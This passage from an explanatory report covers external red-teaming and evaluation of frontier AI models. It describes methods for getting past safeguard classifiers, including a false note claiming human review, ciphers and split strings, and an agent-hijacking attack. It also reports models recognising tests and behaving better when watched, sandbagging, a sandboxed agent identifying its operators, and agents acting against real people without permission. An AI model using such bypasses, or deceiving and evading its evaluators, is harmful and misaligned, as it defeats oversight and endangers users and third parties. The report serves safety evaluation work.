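The UK testers' work with OpenAI led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The testers found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, as well as product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Anthropic's testers found that they could get text past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. Other attacks used ciphers or hid pieces of a harmful string in harmless text. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because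 a patch would have stopped only that attack.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of OpenAI's other protections, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack could let an attacker control the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

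OpenAI stresses that real attackers would not see the monitors' reasoning, know the design details or have accounts that were safe from bans. By the end of testing, developing a universal jailbreak raised so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

This argument is good for finding a jailbreak but weaker for using one. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of raising a flag, and the third flag leads to a ban. An attacker who needs 200 attempts to develop a jailbreak has only about a 0.2% chance of finishing on one account, but someone who uses another person's finished jailbreak needs just one attempt. An attacker can also get around bans by opening new accounts. OpenAI has since worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together, which should make it harder to spread an attack out, at least within one account.

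### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do if misused, such as help develop a weapon.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Grey-box: also token scores, some activations, classifier responses and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | White-box: also gradients, full access to activations and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards any objective |
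| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
| Main benefit | Basic assurance at little risk to security | Better estimates of the model's full capability | Can reveal behaviour that prompts alone would miss |
| Main drawback | Evaluators can sample only a tiny share of possible inputs | Token scores can reveal design secrets, and leaked results could help attackers | Evaluators could reverse-engineer the model or even recover its weights |
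| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Developers can reduce the risks of deeper access by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators accounts that expire, or having evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues think measures like these, which other industries already use, can probably make deeper access safe enough.

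The names of the levels can be misleading, because "black-box" here covers more than the public product. It can include unguarded versions of the model, its raw chain of thought and the ability to turn off safety classifiers. The helpful-only models that OpenAI supplied would therefore count as black-box access, while Anthropic's classifier scores would count as grey-box. Two evaluators could both report AL1 access even if one faced the full safeguards and the other faced none.

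Limited time also restricts what outside evaluators can test. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed. By contrast, the UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards continued from May to August 2025.

### What the EU code asks for

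The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the EU's code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, says evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

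Companies that sign the code must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and its least guarded one. They may not take action against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

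The code doesn't specify exactly what access is adequate in each case. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to its terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their own interpretation.

### Generous or realistic access

The main argument for generous access is that testers have much less time than attackers. Suppose a team takes 100 days on average to find a flaw with an outsider's access and 10 days with the developer's help, and its chance of finding the flaw is the same each day it searches. In 20 days, the team has an 18% chance of finding it without help ($1-e^{-0.2}$) and an 86% chance with help ($1-e^{-2}$). If ten outside teams each spend 100 days on the product after its release, at least one will almost certainly find the flaw. A short test with an outsider's access would therefore match the access of real attackers but not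 their effort.

Testers with generous access also show what an attacker could do after a leak, which designers should plan for under Kerckhoffs's principle. Their results don't strictly bound the worst case, since they may still miss the best attack, but come closer to doing so than results from a test with less access.

The argument for limited access is that a developer also needs to know what a real attacker could achieve. Bans and query limits are part of the defence, and a test that turns them off can't measure how much they help. A list of flaws found with inside help could lead engineers to spend months on attacks that no outsider could carry out. As in the covering game, preparing for an attacker who knows more than real attackers do has a downside.

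If testers with only an outsider's access break the system, real outsiders can too. If testers with every advantage fail after a long effort, outsiders will probably fail as well. The results are harder to interpret when testers succeed with inside help or fail without it.

### Recording what each finding needed

One exercise can serve both purposes if the testers record, for each flaw, the access they needed to find it and the access someone would need to use it. The two can be very different. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its testers understand the system, but they later tested the released product. Testers might discover the false note about human review by watching classifier scores, but anyone who heard about the note could type it.

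A team could collect the labels in three stages:

1. Attack the public product from ordinary accounts, with all safeguards and bans turned on.
2. Add one kind of access at a time, such as design documents or classifier scores, and note which new flaws turn up.
3. Replay every successful attack on the public product from a new ordinary account.

The team has to start with the least access because it can't forget what it learns later. Anthropic describes the opposite order, in which testers can develop attacks on an unprotected model and then refine them against increasingly strong safeguards. This probably finds flaws faster, but a separate team would then have to estimate what outsiders could find.

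Suppose the whole exercise finds 20 flaws, as follows.

| Group of flaws | Number | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Found with any access | 20 | What an insider could exploit, or an outsider after a serious leak |
| Still work from an ordinary account | 12 | What outsiders could do if someone shared the attacks |
| Found in the first stage | 3 | What one outside team could find unaided in the same time |

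The developer should normally fix the 12 first. Reporting only the 20 would exaggerate the immediate danger, while reporting only the 3 would leave out nine attacks that could spread as soon as one person discovered them.

Labels for the kind of access each flaw required are partly guesses, since testers who had classifier scores can't be sure they would have failed without them. Having a second team try to find the same flaws with less access would make the labels more reliable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what kind of access each flaw in its account depended on.

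### The Zero Energy result

A recent test shows how much the conditions can matter. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a cyber range, a simulated company network that AI models try to break into. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges had a planted weak path for the models to find, but this one did not.

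| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% ($0.05^{1/12}$). But that estimate applies only under the test's conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the task easier: the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

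The first condition was sensible for measuring capability. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", its term for a very high level of cyber capability, and the institute said the results supported this rating. The results don't show what a member of the public could do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can calculate from the 91.5% figure how often a whole attack would succeed, because an attacker makes many requests and can reword those that the model refuses.

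The effect of the missing security team is also uncertain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on all of its network attack challenges but only 52% of its evasion challenges, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Active defenders might therefore have stopped some of the runs. But human defenders can miss intrusions. When red teams from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two critical infrastructure organisations, only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

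The setup error is the hardest of the three to allow for. The institute could have left the safeguards on or added defenders, but it gave the models extra access by mistake. Only new runs without the error could show how much that access helped the models.

Results from different evaluators can seem to conflict when the test conditions aren't reported. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but it broke into the institute's hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be true if the evaluators used different targets, starting access or definitions of "hardened".

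GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network, so it would probably also have failed under stricter conditions. That conclusion applies only to the time and computing power it had. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes separate research in which raising the limit on an agent's computation changed its measured capability.

### When the defenders don't know about the test

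Most tests of AI models focus on what the attacker knows. Banks in the European Union also control what their defenders know. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and national central banks introduced in 2018, testers imitate real attackers against a financial firm's live systems. A small control team at the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the network find out only after it ends. If they knew earlier, they would watch more closely than usual, and the test would measure a level of alertness that a real attacker would rarely meet. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes similar tests compulsory for selected financial firms.

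Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up" from the control team, such as an employee's login details. This resembles the labelled exercise described above. Events before the leg-up show how well the outer defences held, and later events show what an intruder could do inside. The setup error in Zero Energy worked like an unplanned leg-up, so the institute has no earlier stage for comparison.

### When the model recognises a test

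An AI model may likewise be able to tell a test from real use. If the two look the same to the model, they belong to one information set. If it can tell them apart, it may behave well only in tests, or deliberately do badly in them to hide a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as one or the other. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

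Whether a model recognises a test matters for safety only if recognition changes what it does. According to Charnock and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived its testers so rarely that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, said it might have recognised the tests. To investigate, Anthropic suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity linked to recognising artificial situations. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

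Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it thinks they are real, and never when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in

$$(1-0.8)\times 5\% = 1\%$$

of tests, while users will see it in

$$(1-0.1)\times 5\% = 4.5\%$$

of real tasks. The test understates the problem by a factor of 4.5. A model that suspected a test half the time in both settings would misbehave in 2.5% of tasks in each, and the test would be accurate. Evaluators who count how often a model mentions being tested therefore need the same count from real use. A high rate in tests alone doesn't show that the results are wrong, and a low one may mean only that the model keeps its suspicions out of its written reasoning.

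An agent that can run programs can also look for clues in its surroundings. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment in which it put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment didn't test whether these discoveries would change the agent's behaviour in an evaluation.

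The EU code treats a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. Under the code, companies should minimise deception during evaluations and should not train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. The European Commission presents the training rule as a way to protect the evaluations' integrity. The rule should also make it harder for later models to learn what the tests look like.

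A developer could make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks and tools, but this realism carries risks. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Stricter isolation makes such incidents less likely but can also give the model more evidence that it is in a test.
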